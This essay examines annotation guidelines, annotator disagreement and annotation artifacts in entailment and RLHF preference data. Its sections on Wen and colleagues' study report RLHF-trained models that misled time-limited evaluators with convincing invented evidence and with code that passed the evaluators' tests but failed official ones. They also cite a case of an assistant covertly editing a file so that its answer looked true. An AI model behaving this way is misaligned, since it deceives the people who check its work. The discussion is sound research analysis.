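Suppose a user asks whether FeSO4·7H2O is green. One answer is "Yes", and the other is "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green". An annotator who knows no chemistry can't tell whether either answer is correct, or whether the second is about the right compound. The annotator can settle both points with a short search, but it won't show whether this user knows that the name and the formula refer to the same compound. If the user doesn't know that, the second answer is true but doesn't tell them whether FeSO4·7H2O is green.

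A helpfulness guideline therefore has to say both what annotators may look up and what they should assume the user knows. Developers have addressed the user's knowledge in some narrow cases. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors not to assume that "the president" meant the US president, and NVIDIA let its annotators assume that someone writing in Chinese also knew English. For most requests, annotators have to guess what the user knows from the wording, but someone who uses a chemical formula may be a chemist or may have copied it from a label.

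Hiring experts mainly helps with judging whether an answer is true. A chemist will notice a false claim about iron compounds without looking anything up, but may forget that most people can't read the formula. Experts who pick the answer they would rather receive could favour answers that most users can't follow. Under the guideline, experts can be told to judge accuracy as experts and clarity as the likely user would, which is the sort of imagining that RTE annotators had to do for the Yemen pair.

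RTE annotators were not allowed to accept a hypothesis just because they knew it was true, but annotators judging helpfulness sometimes should accept an answer for that reason. If a user asks when people first landed on the moon, an annotator who knows it was 1969 should give that answer full credit. The RTE rule still applies when the user asks for a summary of a document, where a true statement that the document doesn't support may be a fault. A guideline that only tells annotators to "use your background knowledge" is therefore too vague, because the right use depends on the request.

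### Dead links and three-minute checks

Annotators often don't check even simple things. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had instructions to reward honest answers, often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The researchers called such addresses probably one of the simplest possible "lies" to debunk.

Suppose two answers are the same except that one adds a dead link. Every annotator who tries the link prefers the answer without it, while 80 percent of those who don't try it prefer the answer with it. If one annotator in five tries the link, 64 percent of the labels still favour the answer with the dead link, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model should score that answer about 0.58 points higher. More than 37.5 percent of annotators would have to try the link before most labels favoured the answer without it.

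Collecting more labels would not correct a mistake that most crowdworkers share, such as trusting a link because it looks like a source. Mistakes that differ from worker to worker may partly cancel out over many comparisons, which could explain a result from Anthropic. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. They agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, although it had learned from the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was a poor one.

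*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an assistant trains against imperfect judgments of this kind. In the first task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other with a reward model based on judgments of this kind of argument. They then gave 35 experienced readers the question, the passage and the model's argument, and three minutes to decide which answer was right.

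The second task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. The evaluators also became worse at catching errors. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

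| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | model of judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the program from before training, but it was harder to read and passed all the evaluator's own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting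 models misled people much less often.

All the evaluators had relevant experience, and everyone doing the same task had the same time limit, so the study can't show how much an extra ten minutes or a more expert judge would have helped. Wen and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

### A judge that never saw the story

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, looked at the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, although the human evaluators did. The reward models could therefore reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them against the passage.

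The model in training was not much better off, because the code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. When the critics had GPT-4o examine the shortened versions, it judged that 86 to 88 percent contained too little information to determine the answer. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. Training could hardly have taught it to answer correctly, so the most it could learn was to be persuasive.

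They then repeated the training against general preferences, this time giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall here, even without the story, so the missing story can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they still think training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead.

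Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an earlier version of the critique. They wrote that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Some people are in that situation, but a hurried annotator can still look up one or two claims, as Wen and colleagues' own evaluators could. A judge with no passage can't look up any, like an entailment annotator who has to label H without seeing T. The results for the question task are therefore better evidence about judging without the passage than about three-minute checks.

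The dispute complicates the question of what annotators may look up, because if they use a source that the reward model never receives, their labels will depend on information it doesn't have. Annotators who try every link will correctly reject the dead ones, but a standard reward model gets only the text of the address. It may learn to give lower scores to certain kinds of address, or to links in general, including the ones that work. The problem is smaller for well-known facts, because a reward model built from a language model has already learned many of them.

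Checking is harder still when assistants can edit files and run programs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a case where an assistant gives the answer the user hoped for and then, unobserved, changes a file so that the answer appears true. Letting annotators look things up wouldn't help, because the file would seem to confirm the answer. The annotator would need a record of what the assistant had done, and the reward model would need the same record to learn from the annotator's label.

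## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Two annotators who know the same facts and check the same sources can still choose different labels. Entailment researchers usually treated such differences as noise, and either took a majority vote or dropped the pair. The organisers of the first RTE challenge dropped a third of their pairs because annotators disagreed. These methods make sense if every pair has one right label that careless annotators sometimes miss. But if annotators have good reasons for both labels, a majority vote discards a correct reading of the text.

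### Noise or division?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how often each of these happens. They took 100 pairs from each of five data sets, including RTE-2, SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate every pair. Raters used a slider that ran from definitely false to definitely true to show how likely H was, given T. The middle meant that T left the question open. After removing unreliable raters, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

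Random mistakes and real disagreement leave different patterns in the ratings. If everyone is aiming at the same answer and missing by varying amounts, the ratings form one hump around it, which is wider for harder pairs. If people read the pair in two ways, there should be two humps. But a curve with two humps can nearly always fit a set of ratings better than a curve with one, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both curves to about 29 of the ratings for each pair and tested them on ten they had held back. A second hump that appeared by chance would not help predict those ten.

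A curve with one peak fit the ratings well enough for most pairs. In 20 percent of pairs, though, a second peak held more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two curves differed, the one with more peaks usually predicted the new ratings better. The label for one divided pair depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful, and the label for another depended on whether people who confess to something must have done it. Collecting more ratings would only confirm that readers disagree about such words.

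Raters in one study disagreed more when they had more context. The researchers wanted to test whether people disagree because they fill in the missing background of a single sentence differently, so they showed raters the same contrast between two words in three forms: the words alone, a pair of sentences, and a sentence with a paragraph as the text. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Most raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. But when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a large group decided that it ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group still thought the question was open.

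Pavlick and Kwiatkowski called this result exploratory, because longer texts tire readers, who then make more random mistakes. On their other measure, the advantage of the curve with several humps grew from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences but only to 0.22 for paragraphs, so the extra variance in the paragraph ratings may be mostly carelessness. Even so, the added context did not increase agreement.

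The new ratings also differed from the experts' labels. When the researchers divided the slider into three equal parts and took the most common result for each pair, it matched the original label on only 69 percent of the RTE-2 pairs, compared with 79 percent for SNLI. Confusion among the raters is an unlikely explanation, because the crowd's ratings varied slightly less on RTE-2 than on the other data sets. The experts had followed rules that the crowd never saw, so some of the 31 percent mismatch probably comes from the two groups applying different standards, each fairly consistently. The choice of cut-off points on the slider also affects the figure.

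### Why readers of the same sentence disagree

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and for which other researchers had since collected 100 labels each. They found ten causes of disagreement, five of which appear here with shortened examples.

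| Cause | Text | Hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is probable but unstated | A speaker calls something absurd, and Sir James nods | Sir James finds it absurd too | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| A word is vague | Technological advances come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| T and H may concern different people | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir was Mughal Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
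| The time is unclear | Co-requesters cannot restrict a product's release after it is issued | They cannot restrict its release | 90 / 8 / 2 |
| H adds a minor detail | 58 percent of a company's hospital beds are empty | The same, with "said the report" | 97 / 3 / 0 |

Jiang and de Marneffe attributed about 68 percent of the causes of disagreement they counted to the meaning of the sentences, and 20 percent to gaps in the guidelines, which left open, for example, whether the text and the hypothesis concern the same person or time. The remaining 12 percent were habits of annotators, such as overlooking small additions. Tighter guidelines could therefore reduce some of the disagreement, though these shares describe pairs that the two researchers had picked because annotators disagreed about them.

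Agreement can also mislead, as the hospital example shows. The text doesn't mention a report, so on a strict reading it doesn't entail the hypothesis, but 97 of 100 people said it did.

Similar vote counts can have different causes. In the Sir James pair, the votes may reflect doubt that every reader shares, since a nod usually means agreement but doesn't make it certain. In the pair about Jahangir, a reader who assumes that there was only one Mughal Prime Minister can be sure of a contradiction, while another who allows for several can be just as sure that the text doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest asking annotators for explanations or slider ratings, because votes alone can't distinguish shared doubt from confident disagreement.

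### Disagreement about which answer is better

People disagree at least as much about AI assistants' answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each, and a version of HelpSteer2 that includes every annotator's ratings. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By that measure, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The published HelpSteer2, like RTE-1, had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers worked with HelpSteer2's creators to release them.

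They then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why the annotators disagreed. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
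| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the assistant is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Safety may be missing from the HelpSteer2 sample because NVIDIA had told annotators to flag unsafe content.

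These annotators mostly disagreed about what they liked, whereas readers of entailment pairs mostly disagreed about what a sentence meant. Ambiguous requests come closest to the entailment cases. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, while the other produced a command prompt and waited for input. Each answer fits a different reading of the request. But when someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, an annotator who likes the 356-word answer and one who likes the 53-word answer understand the question the same way.

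### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Suppose five annotators compare answers A and B, and three prefer A. If the developer trains on all five labels, the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is lowest when the formula gives A a 60 percent chance of winning, which requires a score gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

As with the 70–30 split earlier, the gap is the same whether five people form two firm camps or all waver. But an assistant that always gives A hardly disappoints anyone if everyone wavers, while with two camps it gives two users in five the answer they like less every time.

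Taking a majority vote before training discards the fact that only 60 percent of annotators chose A in a 3–2 vote. Votes of 3–2 and 5–0 both become the label "A", and training then pushes the scores apart as if everyone had agreed. At a score gap of 2, the loss for the majority label is only 0.13, and a wider gap would lower it further. If training uses all five labels from the 3–2 vote, the average loss at that gap is 0.93, well above its minimum of 0.67 at a gap of 0.41.

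In theory, a model trained on every label should give similar scores to two answers when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to whichever answer it scored higher, on unseen MultiPref pairs.

| Annotators' judgments | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
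|---|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 79% | 67% |
| Agreed on a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Preferred opposite answers | 80% | 66% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 82% | 69% |

Keeping every label made the model less confident about all pairs, but it remained about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. The results for HelpSteer2 were similar. The formula can represent a close vote, but the model also has to predict from the text of a new pair that people will disagree about it, which these models had not learned to do.

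### Hidden context and a small election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the general problem as one of hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. An annotator's identity and understanding of the guideline are usually hidden context. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean thorough and another takes it to mean quick to read, the model has to merge the two standards because its input doesn't show which one each annotator used.

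With unlimited data, and if annotators are equally likely to see any two answers together, Bradley-Terry training provably combines annotators' preferences by ranking the answers with a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the alternatives.

In a hypothetical case, annotators rank three answers to the same question. Sixty percent like the short answer best, then the medium one, then the long one. The other 40 percent like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one.

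| Answer | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% over medium, 60% over long | 0.60 |
| Medium | 40% over short, 100% over long | 0.70 |
| Long | 40% over short, 0% over medium | 0.20 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages gives scores of about 1.55 for the medium answer, 1.24 for the short one and 0 for the long one. The medium answer ranks first, although a majority prefers the short answer to either alternative. The model would predict that 58 percent of people prefer medium to short, when in fact 60 percent prefer short to medium. If annotators had never seen the long answer, the short one would have scored 0.41 higher than the medium one. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third answer that no user will ever receive.

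That isn't necessarily bad, since nobody ranks the medium answer last and a developer might want a compromise. But the training formula and the choice of alternatives produced that compromise without anyone deciding on it.

Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60 percent falsely rank the medium answer last, its Borda count drops to 0.40 and their favourite wins. Annotators paid by the hour may have little reason to do this, but people who care how a chatbot treats a political subject might do it.

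Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. If including the information makes 80 percent of users one point worse off and the other 20 percent 20 points better off, users gain 3.2 points on average. But 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the answer without it scores ln(4), or about 1.39, higher.

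Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also proved that Bradley-Terry training, the standard method, does rank answers by average benefit if the disagreement amounts to the same random noise around every answer. It can fail when annotators fall into groups with different preferences, yet the votes may look the same in both cases. Average benefit is also not clearly the right goal, since it gives more weight to whoever feels most strongly. The researchers warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

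### Removing disagreement or recording it

NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement from HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues had three people rate each answer and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They then kept the three ratings that agreed best. If the first three annotators gave 4, 4 and 1, and the next two gave 4 and 1, the data would record three 4s, and a 3–2 split would look unanimous.

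The team also dropped about 10 percent of the samples because the remaining ratings were still too far apart. In all, it excluded about half of the annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.465 in the early data to 0.791. Clearer instructions and the removal of unreliable annotators caused some of that rise, but selecting ratings that agree raises kappa even if nobody's judgment improves.

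The filtered data worked well on RewardBench, the usual test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. In June 2024, a reward model trained on only about 10,000 pairs scored 92.0 percent and led the benchmark's main ranking. NVIDIA kept the method for HelpSteer3, where Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large remaining disagreements because the task was probably "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something important. Only the second reason involves a mistake, since an annotator who dislikes bullet points, for example, is expressing a preference.

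Another reason to discard some labels, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is that labels often express no real preference. An annotator who sees two nearly identical answers still has to pick one. Averaging such picks with other people's firm opinions doesn't represent anyone better, so the paper argues for checking what the labels measure before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes people who want different things from people who have no preference, which a fixed limit on disagreement can't do.

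The main alternative to majority labels is to keep the vote shares. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed this for entailment. They wanted programs to predict the whole spread of human judgments, so that each application could decide how to handle contested inferences. For preference data, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. With MultiPref as training data, the majority-label models were more accurate on RewardBench, at 75.9 percent against 71.7. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the vote-share models were more accurate, at 59.3 percent against 57.1, and gave more reliable probabilities. With HelpSteer3 as training data, the vote-share models were more accurate on both benchmarks.

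So neither method is clearly more accurate. But accuracy on these benchmarks means picking the official winner of each pair, and a model can do that without predicting how many people disagree.

Vote shares are also expensive to collect. Lambert estimated that a human label costs a dollar or more in 2026, so 50 labels for each of 10,000 pairs would cost at least half a million dollars. Five labels per pair would cost a tenth of that, but if annotators as a whole were split 60–40, most of the five labels would favor the less popular answer about a third of the time.

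### A spread of scores for each answer

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the simplest version, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that annotators prefer A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. A large σ should indicate an answer that some people like and others don't.

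The researchers tried this on Anthropic's 2022 data, which has separate sets of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The observed text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, and 77 percent with the harmlessness labels alone. When they mixed the two sets without identifying which label came from which, the figure fell to 53 percent. A developer could treat a drop like this as a sign that annotators have been following different standards.

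Zhang and colleagues measured how well such models separate divided pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A version of the mean-and-spread model, trained on all the labels and on how strong each preference was, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the ordinary models did, but it still misses many of the cases that divide people.

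Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because comparisons alone can't determine the size of the means or the spreads. A 60 percent preference requires the fraction inside Φ to be about 0.25, which could come from a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues proved that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

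Their solution adds two rough labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. These labels sort answers into bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 percent of people would put an answer above 0 and 50 percent would put it above 1, its mean must be 1 and its spread about 1. If only 60 percent would put it above 0 and the other figure stays the same, the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 4, because many more people dislike the answer.

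With rough labels from an AI judge, the model's RewardBench accuracy on MultiPref data rose to 80.4 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for Bradley-Terry. On PPE-P it was slightly less accurate than Bradley-Terry, at 58.2 percent against 59.3. Some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge, since the new labels add a strong AI model's judgments of which answers are good. The spread that the model learns partly from these labels may also not match the spread among people.

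A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't show that people form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a model that can learn several peaks. The paper reports that, in two data sets with repeated human ratings, disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found for some entailment pairs. The model's outputs more often had several peaks where people disagreed more.

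A developer can use the spread to score answers cautiously, by a low estimate of their value instead of the mean. Fang and colleagues found that this picked answers that scored higher on a larger reward model. But in the Pell Grant example, information about the grant has a mean benefit of 3.2 points and a spread of 8.4. Subtracting the spread from the mean gives a score of −5.2, so the assistant would leave the grant out, just as it would under a majority vote. Penalising disagreement can therefore withhold answers a minority needs, even though it also protects minorities from answers they hate.

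Describing disagreement better also does not guarantee more varied answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that training methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

### Different answers for different people

Developers could also stop looking for one ranking. Korman and colleagues made entailment relative to a group, so that a text could entail something for chemists but not for everyone else. Developers can similarly train a reward model for each group, or give a single reward model information about the user. An assistant could then mention the Pell Grant to a student who qualifies for it and leave it out for other students.

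This requires data that developers often don't have. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of methods for combining preferences, notes that even finding the best single assistant for several types of user may require knowing each annotator's type. Preference data often doesn't record that.

A method that needs fewer resources is to put a user's past choices in the reward model's input. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in such histories to test whether models understood them. About 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same after the swap. The models did use the history, which raised training accuracy on one data set from about 48 percent to 97 percent. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as what the user had asked about, rather than on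 which answers the user liked. Their alternative adjusts a small part of the model's parameters to each past choice, and it beat other methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

Developers can also have AI annotators imitate particular people. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that these annotators imitate some people more accurately than others, which can leave some preferences poorly represented in training. They therefore collect a limited number of human labels where they estimate the labels will benefit people most. In tests on four role-play data sets, this method improved predictions even for people whose labels the model had not been trained on.

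When annotators disagree because a request is unclear, the assistant can ask the user what they meant, whereas RTE annotators couldn't ask a newspaper reporter what a sentence meant. The user who wanted a PostgreSQL server could have said in a few words which kind of answer would help. But asking takes the user's time, and Anthropic's 2022 instructions marked down a reply that asked for a description it didn't need.

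AI judges may discourage useful questions too. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge give answers to ambiguous requests a score out of ten. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In a small sample from another benchmark, the answer that asked for clarification lost in five cases out of six. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to favor guessing what the user meant over asking.

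### The case for a single standard

Adapting to each user is a serious problem when the disagreement is about facts or values, because people on every side would be told they were right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an assistant can reflect the range of opinion in a population and still shift towards whatever view each user has just expressed. It is useful for a reward model to learn that a user prefers short answers, but if it learned that the user prefers agreement, it would reward flattery.

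Some disagreements also have a right answer. Errors contributed to the disagreement in 14 percent of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. If three annotators out of five miss a false claim, neither the majority label nor the 60–40 split is a good target. The developer needs to find the mistake and correct the labels.

Many uses also require a decision. Jiang and de Marneffe give the example of fact-checking, where a program must eventually classify a claim as misinformation or not. They explored letting entailment programs return more than one label so that users can see the possible readings, but somebody still has to act on the result. Similarly, an assistant that receives a possibly dangerous request has to comply or refuse. A developer may reasonably apply one policy to everyone, such as refusing whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe, even if most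 annotators preferred an answer.

Such a policy differs from a majority vote because the people who wrote it can give reasons for it and others can dispute those reasons, whereas a majority label may depend on who happened to be working that day. The argument for a single standard is therefore strongest where answers can be right or wrong, or where one user's answer could harm other people. It is much weaker for length, the most common cause of disagreement in both data sets. A developer who always gives the 53-word answer about necklaces is consistent, but has no good reason to tell the people who wanted 356 words that they were mistaken.

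## What do models learn when the guideline leaves something unsaid?

Annotators who follow the same guideline often share habits that it doesn't mention. If most of them like long answers, or write "nobody" whenever they need a false sentence, the habit leaves a pattern in the data, called an annotation artifact, and a model may learn that pattern instead of the task. Researchers found artifacts in entailment data by hiding one sentence of each pair from a program and checking whether it could still guess the labels.

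### An overcorrection in the first challenge

The organisers of the first RTE challenge had asked annotators to keep shared words from revealing the label. The annotators overcorrected, and among pairs with very high word overlap, False labels outnumbered True ones. For example, the text "Microsoft was established in Italy in 1985" contains every word of the hypothesis "Microsoft was established in 1985", but the pair is labelled False.

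The PASCAL organisers wrote that this anomaly affected the design or performance of three teams' systems. The teams' own papers describe it as a hindrance or something they discovered later, not a trick they used to raise their scores. Johan Bos and Katja Markert, for example, scored overlap from −1 to 1, and their program learned from the development pairs to answer True above 0.16. It was right on 55.5 percent of the test pairs. When they later fitted the same kind of rule to the test pairs, it answered True between −0.20 and 0.92 and False above 0.92. A program with that rule would have scored higher without understanding the sentences any better.

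### Guessing the label without reading the text

The SNLI workers, who wrote one true, one possible and one false caption for each photo, left a much stronger pattern. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on H alone. It chose the correct label for 67 percent of SNLI pairs and about 53 percent of MultiNLI pairs, while always guessing the most common label would have been right about 35 percent of the time. H alone can't show whether T supports it, so the classifier must have used patterns in how the workers wrote.

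The workers had found quick ways to produce each kind of sentence. To write something definitely true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or changed an exact number to "at least" a smaller one. To write something that might be true, they added a detail, such as that a man was tall or sad, or gave a reason for what he was doing. To write something definitely false, they used "no" or "nobody", or said people were sleeping when the original caption made clear they were awake. The definitely true (entailed) sentences also tended to be short, and the possibly true (neutral) ones tended to be long.

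Each of these sentences followed the instructions, which didn't ask workers to vary their methods. The sample answers may even have encouraged the habits. The sample true caption described animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely tied to entailment. The sample neutral caption described puppies running "to catch a stick", a purpose clause of the kind typical of neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues didn't compare different instructions, so the influence of the samples is a guess.

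Ordinary models, which read both sentences, may also rely on the artifact. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5 percent on the whole SNLI test set, but only 72.7 percent on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Those pairs may be harder for other reasons too, so the drop doesn't prove that the model relied on the same clues as the classifier.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for a shortcut more directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs in which all the words of H appear in T, but T entails H in only half of the pairs. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, the leading model at the time, nearly always answered "entailment", so they were almost perfect on the pairs where T entails H and far worse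 than chance on the rest.

Few examples in MultiNLI would have taught the models otherwise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with complete overlap that were labeled entailment and only 261 that were not. It takes a worker less thought to make a sentence false by adding "not" than by swapping the doctor and the actor. When the researchers added pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT learned to handle them. Larger language models trained on more text have since made far fewer of these mistakes.

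### Length and formatting

Answer length is a well-known counterpart in preference data to word overlap in entailment data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference data sets in which the preferred answer was the longer one in about 56 to 63 percent of pairs. Assistants trained on these preferences wrote longer answers. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, they still got most of the improvement that the real reward models had brought. However, a language model judged the answers, and it may itself have been biased toward long ones.

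*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses one method to detect artifacts in both entailment and preference data. The method measures, in bits, how much a given language model can learn about the label from part of the input. For SNLI, the words that T and H share provided 0.289 bits, almost 30 percent of the 0.969 bits provided by the complete pair. For a set of preferences based on Reddit upvotes, the difference in length alone provided 0.066 bits, compared with 0.117 for the full text of both answers. Length was less informative in Anthropic's helpfulness data, at 0.037 bits.

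Reddit users vote without a guideline on answers written by people, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had a short guideline and judged answers written by models. Either the guideline or the source of the answers could explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the length pattern changed what an assistant wrote. They removed every Reddit pair in which one answer was at least twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000. An assistant trained on the remaining pairs wrote answers averaging 56.6 words, down from 108.8, and its accuracy in predicting preferences fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

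Length still only weakly predicts any single choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that neither length nor similarity to the prompt effectively separates chosen answers from rejected ones, because preference depends on a combination of features.

Recent reward models aren't all biased in the same direction, either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used school mathematics problems because a solution can be shortened or padded without becoming less correct. An older reward model gave higher scores to padded solutions, whereas leading ones could overcorrect and penalise them. The RTE annotators had similarly overcorrected for word overlap.

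Formatting produces larger differences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges and found that they preferred the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 percent of the time. A preference for structure is a fault only where people don't share it. In the same tests, models disagreed with people more than half the time when choosing between vague and specific answers, or between jargon and plain words.

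Ordinary test sets can hide this problem, because the better answer is often also the longer and tidier one. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore collects real comparisons between chatbots in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A reward model that scores answers by length or formatting will fail on these pairs, even if it does well on other tests.

### Scoring an answer without its question

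Reward models can also pass a version of the hypothesis-only test. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took pairs of answers from a leading reward model's training data and replaced each prompt with others from the same data. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values, though they should have changed a great deal because neither answer now addressed the question.

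A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can fit nearly every pair by learning which answer is better in general, because a data set rarely contains the same two answers under two different prompts. Mao and colleagues split each score gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. Suppose two prompts were equally likely to have led to the same pair of answers, and the model gives the first answer a lead of 3 points under one prompt and 1 point under the other. The prompt-free part is the average, 2 points, and the prompt-dependent parts are +1 and −1. Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free part made the reward model more accurate on new prompts.

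In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models score solutions to math problems without the question. They had a model write 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Average accuracy over four test sets was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it, compared with 64.4 percent for a single solution. Altering the numbers in the question changed the scores much more than deleting the question, so the reward model did use the question when it had it. A worked solution probably repeats enough of the problem for the reward model to check whether the steps fit together.

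Those reward models were trained on labels of "correct" and "incorrect", not on preferences, so a vague idea of helpfulness can't have caused the result. The test is also weaker evidence of a flaw than its entailment counterpart. A sentence about a man sleeping is neither entailed nor contradicted until someone supplies a text, but a reward model should give an incoherent or false answer a lower score whatever the prompt, because such an answer is bad for almost any question.

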